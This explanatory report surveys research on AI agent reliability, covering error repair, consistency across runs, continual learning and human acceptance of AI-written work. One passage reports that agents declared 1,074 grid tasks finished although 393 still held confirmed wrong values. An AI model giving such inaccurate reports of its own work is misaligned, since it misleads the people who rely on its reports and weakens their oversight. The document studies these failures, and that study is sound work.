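In one experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers stopped the work at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value and a tool had confirmed the entry. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. The score is the share of the next few wrong or unfinished entries that ended up correct:

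| What the new model saw | Entries that ended up correct |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| The history and a note without useful content | 51% |
| The history and a note that named the mistake and gave the correct value | 66% |
| A falsified history in which the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

Both models were able to use a clear statement of what had gone wrong, so much of their difficulty was probably in noticing it. The falsified history also contained the correct value, but it implied that nothing was left to fix. The scores may understate what the models could do, because a 24-step limit cut most attempts short.

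In another experiment, AI agents tried to change data in simulated everyday apps, and the researchers controlled both whether each change took effect and what message the agents received. When the change had not taken effect, the agents finished 45% of tasks after a truthful error message and 28% after a false report of success. The agents evidently relied on the message even though they could have checked the data.

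These results limit what we can conclude from the adding task, where a clean history helped. Deleting mistakes from a history is harmless only if they had no effects outside it. Harnesses often shorten or clean up the history of a long task, and removing a failed step without undoing its effects can leave the agent worse off.

An agent's own report of success is also weak evidence. The histories for the grid experiment came from 1,350 runs. The agents declared 1,074 of these finished, but 393 of those 1,074 grids still contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed.

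Planted or selected mistakes may differ from those that occur in ordinary work. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined 1,259 recordings of agents using desktop programs and websites, and found 1,403 mistakes. The agents corrected 55% of the mistakes in desktop tasks and 33% of those in web tasks, usually within two or three steps.

The desktop recordings cover three models, all of them now old. Dividing the mistakes by the number of recordings makes it possible to separate better repair from fewer mistakes:

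| Model | Mistakes per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired mistakes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.8 | 61% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left two-thirds fewer mistakes unrepaired than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made about half as many mistakes and repaired a larger share of them. Repair therefore improved in 2025, but making fewer mistakes contributed slightly more to the decline. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer mistakes unrepaired because it made fewer.

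Repairing only some mistakes did little good. In runs with mistakes, agents completed the task 60% of the time when they repaired every mistake, 18% when they repaired some, and 21% when they repaired none. This fits the idea that one unrepaired mistake usually, but not always, ruins a task. Task difficulty may also explain part of the difference, since agents probably repair more of their mistakes on easier tasks.

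Agents also repaired 76% of later mistakes if they had already repaired one of the same type in the same run, but 48% if they had repaired one of a different type. They may have reused a solution that had worked, or that type of mistake may have been easy to fix.

A model can also come up with a workable new plan without identifying exactly what went wrong. *ParaRecover* (2026) tested whether models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could locate and recover from errors when an agent uses several tools at once. The models scored below 70 on average, but at least 89% of their new plans could complete the task.

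None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The steep rise in the longest time horizons suggests that the newest models can repair some of their mistakes, but it doesn't show what share they repair.

### How consistent are models from run to run?

Two agents can each score 80% on a test and be useful in different ways. One always completes the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of completing any task. If a client needs five correct results in a row on one task, the first agent will deliver them on 80% of tasks, whereas the second has only a 33% chance of doing so on any task. But the second agent is better if someone can easily recognise a correct result, because it will almost certainly produce one within five attempts.

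Researchers at Princeton University measured such differences. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests included 165 tasks for a general assistant and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. If it succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, its consistency on the task is

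(2*p* − 1)².

Five successes or five failures in five runs give a consistency of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04, so a single deviation lowers the score sharply.

Consistency remained low for all models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. Overall reliability, which also covers how well models handle disturbances and estimate their chances of success, improved only slightly in two years. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the others.

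A newer model can complete many more tasks than an older one without scoring higher on reliability, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. A buyer who wants to know how often a job will go wrong needs both accuracy and reliability scores.

The team also made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, through errors such as timeouts and malformed replies. Most models completed nearly as many tasks as before. Models seem to be good at recovering from obvious failures, which are also the easiest to practise in training. This is consistent with the evidence that models overlook their own mistakes, because a timeout comes with an error message, while a wrong entry in a ledger often comes with a confirmation.

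Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble than broken tools did, although the newest models were somewhat less sensitive to it. Models also got better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Some of the newest models were worse at this than their predecessors on the general-assistant tasks. An employer who checks only the answers a model is unsure about may therefore miss many of its mistakes.

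### A setback in Minecraft

A run by GPT-6 Astra shows what recovery involves when an agent can't undo the damage. The company Vals AI let the model play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and survive attacks by monsters, for 141 hours. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that the model got further than any AI system had before.

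Astra had stored its most valuable items in a chest. An exploding monster called a creeper destroyed the chest and the bed that marked where Astra would return after dying. Astra found this out later and spent the next several hours doing little besides farming potatoes.

Astra's potato farming is not evidence of a mood, though Vals wrote that the model "appeared defeated". Astra may have kept to a safe way of getting food because it had no workable plan for replacing what it had lost. It did become more careful, at one point identifying a tall green object as sugar cane rather than a creeper. But to recover, the agent has to rebuild what it lost and return to its original goal, as well as take precautions against another explosion.

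One run can't show how often Astra recovers from setbacks. A different harness that kept a better record of long-term goals might have got it back on course sooner. The 141 hours of play also don't amount to a 141-hour time horizon, because time horizons are based on how long tasks take humans.

### What to measure before relying on an agent

The average score a developer reports leaves out most of what a firm needs to know before it lets an agent work unsupervised. A firm that wants an agent to reconcile its invoices with its bank statements each month should have the agent do the same month several times from the same starting point and check whether every run is correct. Repeating this for several months would show how often all the runs are correct, and whether failures are random or always occur in months with, say, foreign payments. The firm should also reword the instructions in some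 runs, since its staff won't phrase them identically every month.

The firm should then look at the worst result as well as the average. An invoice left open for someone to review takes a few minutes to handle, but a payment to the wrong supplier may never be recovered. Rabanser and colleagues leave harmful actions out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. In their customer-service tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare in the newest models, but a firm that runs thousands of transactions will encounter rare events.

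Finally, the firm should plant a mistake and see whether the agent repairs it. It could start 40 runs from a correct, half-finished set of accounts, and 40 from the same accounts with one payment matched to the wrong invoice. If 32 of the first group and 20 of the second end with correct accounts, the agent recovers from about 20/32, or 63%, of such mistakes. This gives a rough value for *r* in the step-error formula if the mistake always spoils the accounts unless the agent repairs it. Some planted mistakes should trigger an error message and others look like finished work, because an agent that handles the first kind well may never notice the second.

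## Judge how much the lack of continual learning matters

An agent that repairs every mistake during a task can still make the same mistakes in the next one, as the bookkeeping system did with the building firm's private fuel purchases. Continual learning means that a system keeps improving from experience after deployment, without losing earlier skills. Some writers think its absence is the main reason models with excellent test scores replace so few employees. Others think existing methods can make up for it, or developers will soon solve the problem.

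### Four processes that people call learning

A model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. An AI system can seem to learn from its users while its weights stay exactly the same, so it helps to separate four processes:

| Process | What it keeps | What it loses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the current context | Everything in the session, word for word | All of it when the session ends | More text to process at every step |
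| Reading and writing notes | Whatever went into the notes | Skills and reasons that nobody put into words | Finding the right note and removing outdated ones |
| Retraining on collected experience | New skills, stored in the weights | Possibly some earlier skills | Data, computing power and fresh testing |
| Changing weights during use | New skills, if the system saves the changed weights | Possibly some earlier skills | Extra computing during work, and often a separate set of weights for each user |

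A model's context is all the text it can see while it works, including instructions, files and the conversation so far. In June, Patel (2025) described writing an essay with a model passage by passage. The first few suggestions were bad, so he rewrote them and showed the model his versions. After about four paragraphs the suggestions became good, but the model lost its grasp of his style when the session ended. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this loss to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

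A harness can extend a session by summarizing the conversation. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often reversed hard-won improvements afterward because the summary left out the reasons for them.

Notes survive from one session to the next. *Continual Learning Exam (2026)*, a benchmark of professional work, comes with a general formula that shows how they differ from retraining:

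(new weights, new notes) = *U*(old weights, old notes, experience).

Here *U* is whatever procedure turns experience into changes. Most current agents change only the notes, which can include facts, lessons from failures and reusable procedures. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents (2026)* points out that a system that saves notes freely soon accumulates duplicate and contradictory notes. If the building firm starts using its fuel card for business in June, the system has to find the new note and ignore the one from March.

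### Why retraining can erase old skills

A company could collect a year of corrections and retrain the model on them, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, which *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models (2026)* describes as a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks after an update on later ones. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey, traces the finding to a 1989 study of neural networks, in which training on new tasks changed the same weights that solved old tasks.

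A network with two weights can show the problem. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which it does with both weights at 1. The new task is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only the first weight affects the new output, so training raises that weight to 3 and leaves the other at 1. The network now solves the new task, but on the old one it outputs 4 instead of 2.

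The network forgot the old task because the new examples contain no information about it. It could have learned both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 would solve them. One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. This works here, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

Another remedy, regularisation, penalises changes to the weights. Suppose training minimises the squared error on the new task plus the squared change in the first weight. The weight then stops at 2, and the network gets both tasks wrong: it outputs 2 on the new task, where the correct answer is 3, and 3 on the old task, where the correct answer is 2. Researchers call this tension between keeping old skills (stability) and acquiring new ones (plasticity) the stability-plasticity trade-off. A developer can also freeze the old weights and add a small new set for each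 task, but then something has to choose the right set each time.

### Patel's case that the gap blocks automation

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models for his podcast. He asked them to tidy transcripts and pick out clips to post, which are short, language-only tasks, and he rated the results five out of ten. He kept paying people to do this work because they got better at it by noticing what he and his audience liked, without anyone building a training programme for each part of the job.

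He compares prompting to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

Patel's argument depends on three premises. The first is that employees are valuable mainly because they build up context and improve with practice. The second is that models can't do the same, because they lose what they learn in a session and written instructions preserve too little of it. The third is that there is no obvious way to add such learning to current models, so the gap will last for years. He concludes that office jobs will stay hard to automate even if models can do many of the individual tasks.

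Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, companies could collect data on each kind of office task and automate the work within five years. *Transformer*'s "Teaching AI to learn" reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with Patel that continual learning is a major bottleneck.

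In December 2025, Patel added an argument based on developers' practice of training office skills into models one by one. He wrote that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. People don't need a special training phase for every piece of software they may use.

This dilemma is too strict. Accountants can learn on the job, but they still take courses first because employers would rather not teach bookkeeping from scratch. Similarly, if a model could learn as well as a person does, its developer might still teach it common skills once so that each customer doesn't have to. Patel accepts this for tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs also require skills specific to one company.

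His example of such a skill is more convincing than the dilemma. A biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model for this would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a biologist has many such small tasks. Somebody would need to build a separate training process for each one, whereas a new colleague could learn from a few remarks.

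### Which premise each reply denies

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered the June essay in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress, because longer contexts and better systems around the models may be enough. In his view, a model doesn't have to learn as people do to be as useful as they are. For example, the harness could show the model twenty labelled dots from the laboratory's slides with every request.

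Whether Lambert is right depends on how much of an employee's knowledge can be put into a context, and on how well models use it. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one participant objects that a model can only draw conclusions within the range of ideas it can already represent, however long its context is. If so, more context would help a model apply a familiar kind of rule, as it might when identifying macrophages from twenty labelled dots, but would not help it acquire a truly new skill, such as playing the saxophone.

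The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with much of Patel's essay but thinks the gap between how people and models learn is one of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning can do the same. Models learn less than people do from each example, and their judgements of their own work are less likely to stay accurate when used as a training signal. He expects both weaknesses to shrink.

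Even a difference of degree between how people and models learn can decide whether a product works. If a person needs five corrections to learn a preference and a model needs 1,000, a firm that makes 20 corrections a month would need more than four years to teach the model. A developer that pooled corrections from 1,000 such firms could collect 1,000 in less than two days, but the model would learn only the preferences that the firms share. It would not learn how a particular builder likes his invoices done.

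Greenblatt also disputed that learning on the job is the main ability models lack. He thought other weaknesses mattered more for most useful tasks, since the models of mid-2025 couldn't match what a software engineer could do in three hours. That objection has weakened as models have improved. If the best models can now complete programming tasks that take a person about a week, their other weaknesses have shrunk, and a lack of lasting memory is more likely to be what limits them.

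In a comment on Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that continual learning is missing but denies that the gap will last. He expects AI to surpass human programmers first and then speed up AI research, so that a method that seems likely to take until 2032 arrives much sooner. He therefore gave even odds of humanlike learning by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032. In *AI 2027*, developers start with a crude solution, retraining the model every week, and eventually every day, on data that increasingly comes from real work.

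Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. But an AI researcher can make up for poor memory more easily than an AI podcast editor can, because AI experiments leave code, measurements and written reports, which are much easier to record in notes than an editor's sense of what is funny. The stronger doubt about Kokotajlo's reply is whether AI can speed up research as a whole, not just programming, as much as he expects.

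Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks the gap may close soon. In August 2025 he claimed to have "some evidence" that the problem is easier than it looks. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) quotes him on two possible solutions, which are training models specifically to learn from their context and updating their weights while they work. He called such ideas "very close to the ideas we have now". This contradicts Patel's claim that there is no obvious way to add continual learning. Amodei may know of unpublished results, but his company sells the models, so his remark alone is weak evidence.

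### A definition of AGI that scores memory separately

Khoja is one of more than thirty co-authors of *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the paper's term for continual learning. Models get no credit for using a very long context to imitate lasting memory, which Khoja and Hiscott call a "capability contortion".

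With these weights, a model perfect at everything else would score 90% without remembering anything from one week to the next. Such a total could seriously mislead an employer. Khoja and Hiscott themselves say that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest part, which an average conceals. To score over 95%, the level they use for their forecast, a model would need at least half marks for memory.

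Khoja and Hiscott nevertheless think the gap can be closed. They distinguish ordinary engineering from "standard breakthroughs", such as the first reasoning models of 2024, and "paradigm shifts", such as pretrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They expect continual learning to need a standard breakthrough, and ordinary engineering to close almost all the other gaps. On this basis, Khoja gave a 50% chance of a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

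Their view that one standard breakthrough is enough is a judgement, because they have no trend in memory scores to extrapolate. Scores for vision and reasoning have risen, but both memory scores are zero. They also call this gap the most uncertain of all. Better evidence requires a test on which systems that learn a little score higher than systems that don't learn at all.

### How to tell learning from ability

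A system can score high on a series of related tasks without learning anything, because a strong model may do every task well from the start, while a weaker one starts badly and improves. A rising score doesn't prove learning either, because the later tasks may be easier.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, solve this by running each system twice. In one run it keeps what it gathered on earlier tasks, and in the other it starts every task afresh. The gain is the difference between the two scores, so the difficulty of a task and the model's existing ability affect both sides equally. To compare different kinds of task, the team divides by the room for improvement:

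normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

Take two invented systems on a test with a maximum of 100:

| System | Score without memory | Score with memory | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80 | 82 | 10% |
| Weak model | 40 | 55 | 25% |

A firm that wants good work next week should choose the strong model. But the weak model makes better use of its experience, which matters to a forecaster tracking whether AI systems are getting better at learning.

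The benchmark covers six fields, including software, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks. Each field contains a pattern that a system can discover only by working in that field. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The score is the share of queries left unused, so a system that uses 12 gets 20% and one that uses three gets 80%. The database has obscure labels and records prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so the system has to drop some of what it learned.

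ARC-AGI-3 also rewards learning, but only within a single game. In *Continual Learning Bench*, lessons from one problem have to help with the next.

### What the 2026 tests found

Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of giving a model memory. The simplest keeps the whole history in the context. Another gives the model a notepad where it writes its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ones that seem relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six fields. A reward of zero means the system did as well as GPT-5.4 without memory.

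| Memory and model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $50 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
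| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |

The best system thus achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. This shows that models can improve on the abilities they have out of the box, but by less than a good employee would. Systems often failed to correct an early mistaken assumption despite feedback that it was wrong. Results also varied between fields. Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible improvement in sales forecasting, but the leading system learned almost nothing from a series of medical studies full of misleading correlations.

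Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost more than its Sonnet 4.6 but had no higher gain, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better learner. However, the margins of error are several points wide, so most of the top systems could rank in a different order. The team concludes that keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. This is true of ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 had practically the same gain as the full history when both were used with GPT-5.4.

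The team also split the gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when only older lessons can help. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, when the system can learn from new feedback. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well, while the full-history setup and Claude Code adapted quickly. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from repeated practice in the same conditions. Both numbers matter to an employer whose suppliers and software change every few months.

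These results partly support Lambert, because the most successful method was just a long context. But each series had only tens of problems, and years of work would produce far more text than a context can hold. The team did not test any system that changes its weights or any of the leading models of late 2026.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) examines how the order and choice of tasks affect such results. It compares ordinary series of tasks, where earlier work may not help with later tasks, to controlled series, where a later task can reuse part of a solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from an earlier one. The ordinary series barely distinguished between memory designs, while the controlled series showed more clearly which designs picked up useful lessons.

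Memory often helped agents little, and sometimes made them worse, on ordinary series of tasks and on new tasks outside the series. An agent that has just fixed one program may apply the same fix to another program with a different fault. *Agent Plasticity (2026)* notes that AgentCL evaluates plasticity, stable reuse and generalisation to new tasks, because an agent can be good at one and bad at another. A test with only closely related tasks would miss the harm that irrelevant memories can do.

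*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests newer models on 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. Later levels build on earlier ones through shared data, tools, strategies and knowledge of the user. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks.

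These figures don't show how much the agents learned. An agent with the same 76% chance of passing every level it reaches, and no ability to learn, would also pass about 47.7% of levels, and it would finish all five in 26% of tasks. The real agents may have learned just enough to keep up with rising difficulty, or they may have learned nothing. The reported median gain of 5.3 percentage points compares one attempt per level with a setup that gives agents feedback and a second try when they fail, so some of the gain comes from correcting the work at hand rather than from lasting memory. Running every level with and without the agent's stored notes would show how much it learned.

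### A model that edited its own weights

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can improve its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, had improved its own. The model received its graded answers to practice math problems and wrote code that read and changed its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to test a change. The software blocked ordinary training, so every change came from the model's own code.

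In one session, the model found that about 80% of its answers ran out of space, although 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It compared the network's internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, which gave a direction *u* along which the two differed. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two of its weight matrices:

new *W* = *W* − 0.05 × *u* *u*ᵀ *W*.

This raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions in which their software also tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edits in five sessions and submitted them in three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, on 490 unseen problems with eight answers each.

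The result is notable because the improvement stayed in the weights and needed no larger model. But the best edit worked partly by reducing the number of answers that ran out of space, so the model may have become better at stopping without learning any new mathematics. Related work supports this reading. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit two much smaller models. Astra stopped one from repeating itself endlessly but couldn't improve the other, which rarely repeated itself.

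The gains also did not accumulate, because every session started from the original weights. Fan and colleagues nonetheless describe the model in use as getting better and better. The three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points over the same starting point. Three unrelated edits would come in rising order one time in six, so the order is no evidence that the model built on earlier sessions.

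The experiment covers one model family, and the gains are on mathematics problems with known answers. Under the same conditions, the version with 9 billion weights added random noise to itself, and its score fell from 47.5% to zero. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November. A bookkeeper has to learn from occasional remarks rather than thousands of graded problems, and keep last year's skills while learning this year's. The experiment tests neither ability, so even if others confirm the result, it won't be an example of a model learning a job. It does make Amodei's idea of updating weights during work a little more plausible.

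### When the gap matters

How much the lack of continual learning matters depends on how long the work lasts and how much of it a newcomer can guess. Suppose a firm's bookkeeping has 20 unusual rules, and each comes up once a month. A new bookkeeper breaks each rule once and then remembers it, while a system without memory breaks all 20 every month. A system that keeps notes still breaks four rules a month after the first, because they depend on judgement that nobody has managed to put into words. A more capable model without memory guesses 15 of the rules from the start and breaks the other five every month.

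| Worker | Mistakes in the first month | Mistakes in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| New bookkeeper | 20 | 20 |
| System without memory | 20 | 240 |
| System with notes | 20 | 64 |
| More capable model without memory | 5 | 60 |

For a one-month project, the bookkeeper's ability to learn makes no difference, and the more capable model does best. The model's total mistakes stay below the bookkeeper's for the first three months and equal them after four. After that, the bookkeeper has made fewer in total, and the gap grows by five mistakes every month.

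Patel is therefore most likely to be right about long jobs with many unwritten rules. But greater general ability can reduce mistakes even if models never learn on the job, because a model doesn't have to learn a rule that it can infer. Keeping notes can reduce them further. If the more capable model also kept notes, and could write down four of the five rules it couldn't guess, it would make five mistakes in the first month and one in each later month. That is 16 in the first year, fewer than the bookkeeper makes, although the model's total would pass the bookkeeper's early in the second year.

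## Compare scores with finished work that people accept

Better memory, repair and general ability can all reduce an AI system's mistakes, but a client sees only the finished work. Some researchers therefore ask people who know a trade to inspect an AI system's work and decide whether they would accept it. These reviewers usually accept much less of it than automatic scores would suggest, though the gap depends on the kind of work and how closely they look.

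### Code that passes its tests

In March 2026, METR directly compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, with reviews by open-source maintainers. The benchmark counts a code change as correct if it passes a set of tests, some of which are faulty. In a real open-source project, a maintainer reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the official version. METR paid four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written changes much as they would in their normal work. The changes came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results describe the AI of 2024 and 2025.

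The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to see whether the tests reject good work, and found that they did on only one of the 27 problems involved. It therefore counted every change that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject.

Maintainers also reject some good human work, so METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets a corrected rate of 50%.

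The corrected acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, and the uncorrected rate was 34.9 points below it. The averages themselves follow from these two gaps. If *a* is the automatic score and *m* is the uncorrected acceptance rate, then

*a* − *m* = 34.9 and *a* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2.

The solution is *a* ≈ 58 and *m* ≈ 23, which makes the corrected rate about 33%. The maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the changes that had passed the tests. The corrected figure is a little over 40%, which METR describes as roughly half.

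The correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one. This may not be quite right, because the maintainers might have recognised some of the human changes, which their own projects had merged. On the other hand, a project's standards can change after it merges something. On average, the maintainers thought the human changes were about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so they probably rejected many of them over finishing touches.

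However, finishing touches don't explain the gap for the AI changes. When METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% finished, the corrected success rates were still only about half the automatic scores.

Some of the rejected changes did not solve the reported problem, some solved it but broke something else, and others worked but were badly written, for example with wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The difference matters to a buyer because an engineer can tidy up clumsy code in minutes but may need hours to find out why a program no longer works. The faults in newer models' changes had become less serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially worse than the Anthropic models.

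METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and send a revised version. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The gap therefore shows how far a passing test score overstates the quality of a first draft. METR also made acceptance easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a real contributor would normally have to supply.

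Acceptance also rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. If that continued, a forecaster who relied on the automatic score would be further off every year. But the evidence for this is weak. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

A later experiment shows that maintainers can be much more receptive to models' work when the aim is easy to measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR had six models look for ways to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the project's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the models' ideas could be used in principle, though many were unoriginal.

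That 70% isn't comparable to the acceptance rates above, because a maintainer who calls an idea usable in principle hasn't agreed to merge it. Usable ideas also produced only small speedups. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise.

### Freelance projects from brief to delivery

Programmers can at least run code to see whether it works, but the Remote Labor Index covers many products that a client has to look at, listen to or open in a design program. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025 and reported a best automation rate of 2.5%. The 240 projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Each comes with the client's brief, any input files, and the work that a paid professional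 delivered.

Because the human judges either accept a result or reject it, the automation rate gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough. The first five rates in this table come from the Center for AI Safety, and the last three come from the November ranking that Welingelichte Kringen reported:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
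| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The Center first published Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, a difference of about one project. The gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 was far larger, at 56 projects, which is more than Fable 5.1 had completed in total. The July record was therefore a very poor guide to what AI could do by the end of the year.

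A rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work by value, because a small logo counts as much as a long animation. Nor does it mean that a client saves 41.3% of the cost. Suppose the client tries an AI system first and hires a professional only if the result is unacceptable. Let *H* be the professional's fee, *k* the cost of the AI's attempt, *v* the cost of checking it, and *a* the automation rate. The client saves money on average if

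*a* × *H* > *k* + *v*.

A professional might charge $600 for a project. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and checking the result might cost another $60. At these prices, trying the AI first saves money only if the automation rate exceeds 35%. At 15.8%, it raises the average cost from $600 to about $715. At 41.3%, it lowers the cost to about $562, if the newer model costs no more to run. The automation rate can therefore rise for a long time without making a difference to clients and then start to matter quite suddenly.

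The threshold is lower if the client can tell in advance which projects suit AI. A firm that mostly does data analysis might find AI worth trying long before an animation studio does. The threshold is higher if checking requires an expert, because *v* then becomes a large part of the total cost.

### Why projects fail

Three of the Center's examples show Fable 5's progress by July, but none of its results would have been acceptable as finished work.

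In the first, a client wanted an existing engagement ring redesigned around a differently shaped stone, with a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. A jeweller would notice this at once. The agent would have to turn the model around on the screen and look closely at the prongs, which takes a different skill from writing the script that builds the ring.

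The second project was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, with a recorded voice as the only input. The newer models produced smoother animation and matched it better to the sound. But an agent that sees the screen as a series of still images can't watch the result as a client would. It has to pick out individual frames, work out what happens between them, and compare the timing with the recording.

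The third project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would not have noticed the problem until somebody tried to build from the model.

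File handling matters in such projects because the deliverables have to agree with each other and open in the client's software. If the agent moves a wall in the floor plan, it has to move the same wall in the 3D model and render the picture again. The project fails if the picture is good but the plan is outdated, even if the agent could have produced each correctly.

According to the Center, agents were weakest at computer use, which means operating ordinary programs through the screen. Its harness gave them a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, so they didn't fail for lack of tools. Some of these programs also accept typed commands, which suit a language model better than menus and sliders do, but the agent still has to inspect the result. An agent that interprets images poorly can follow every step of a design procedure and still not see that the product is ugly.

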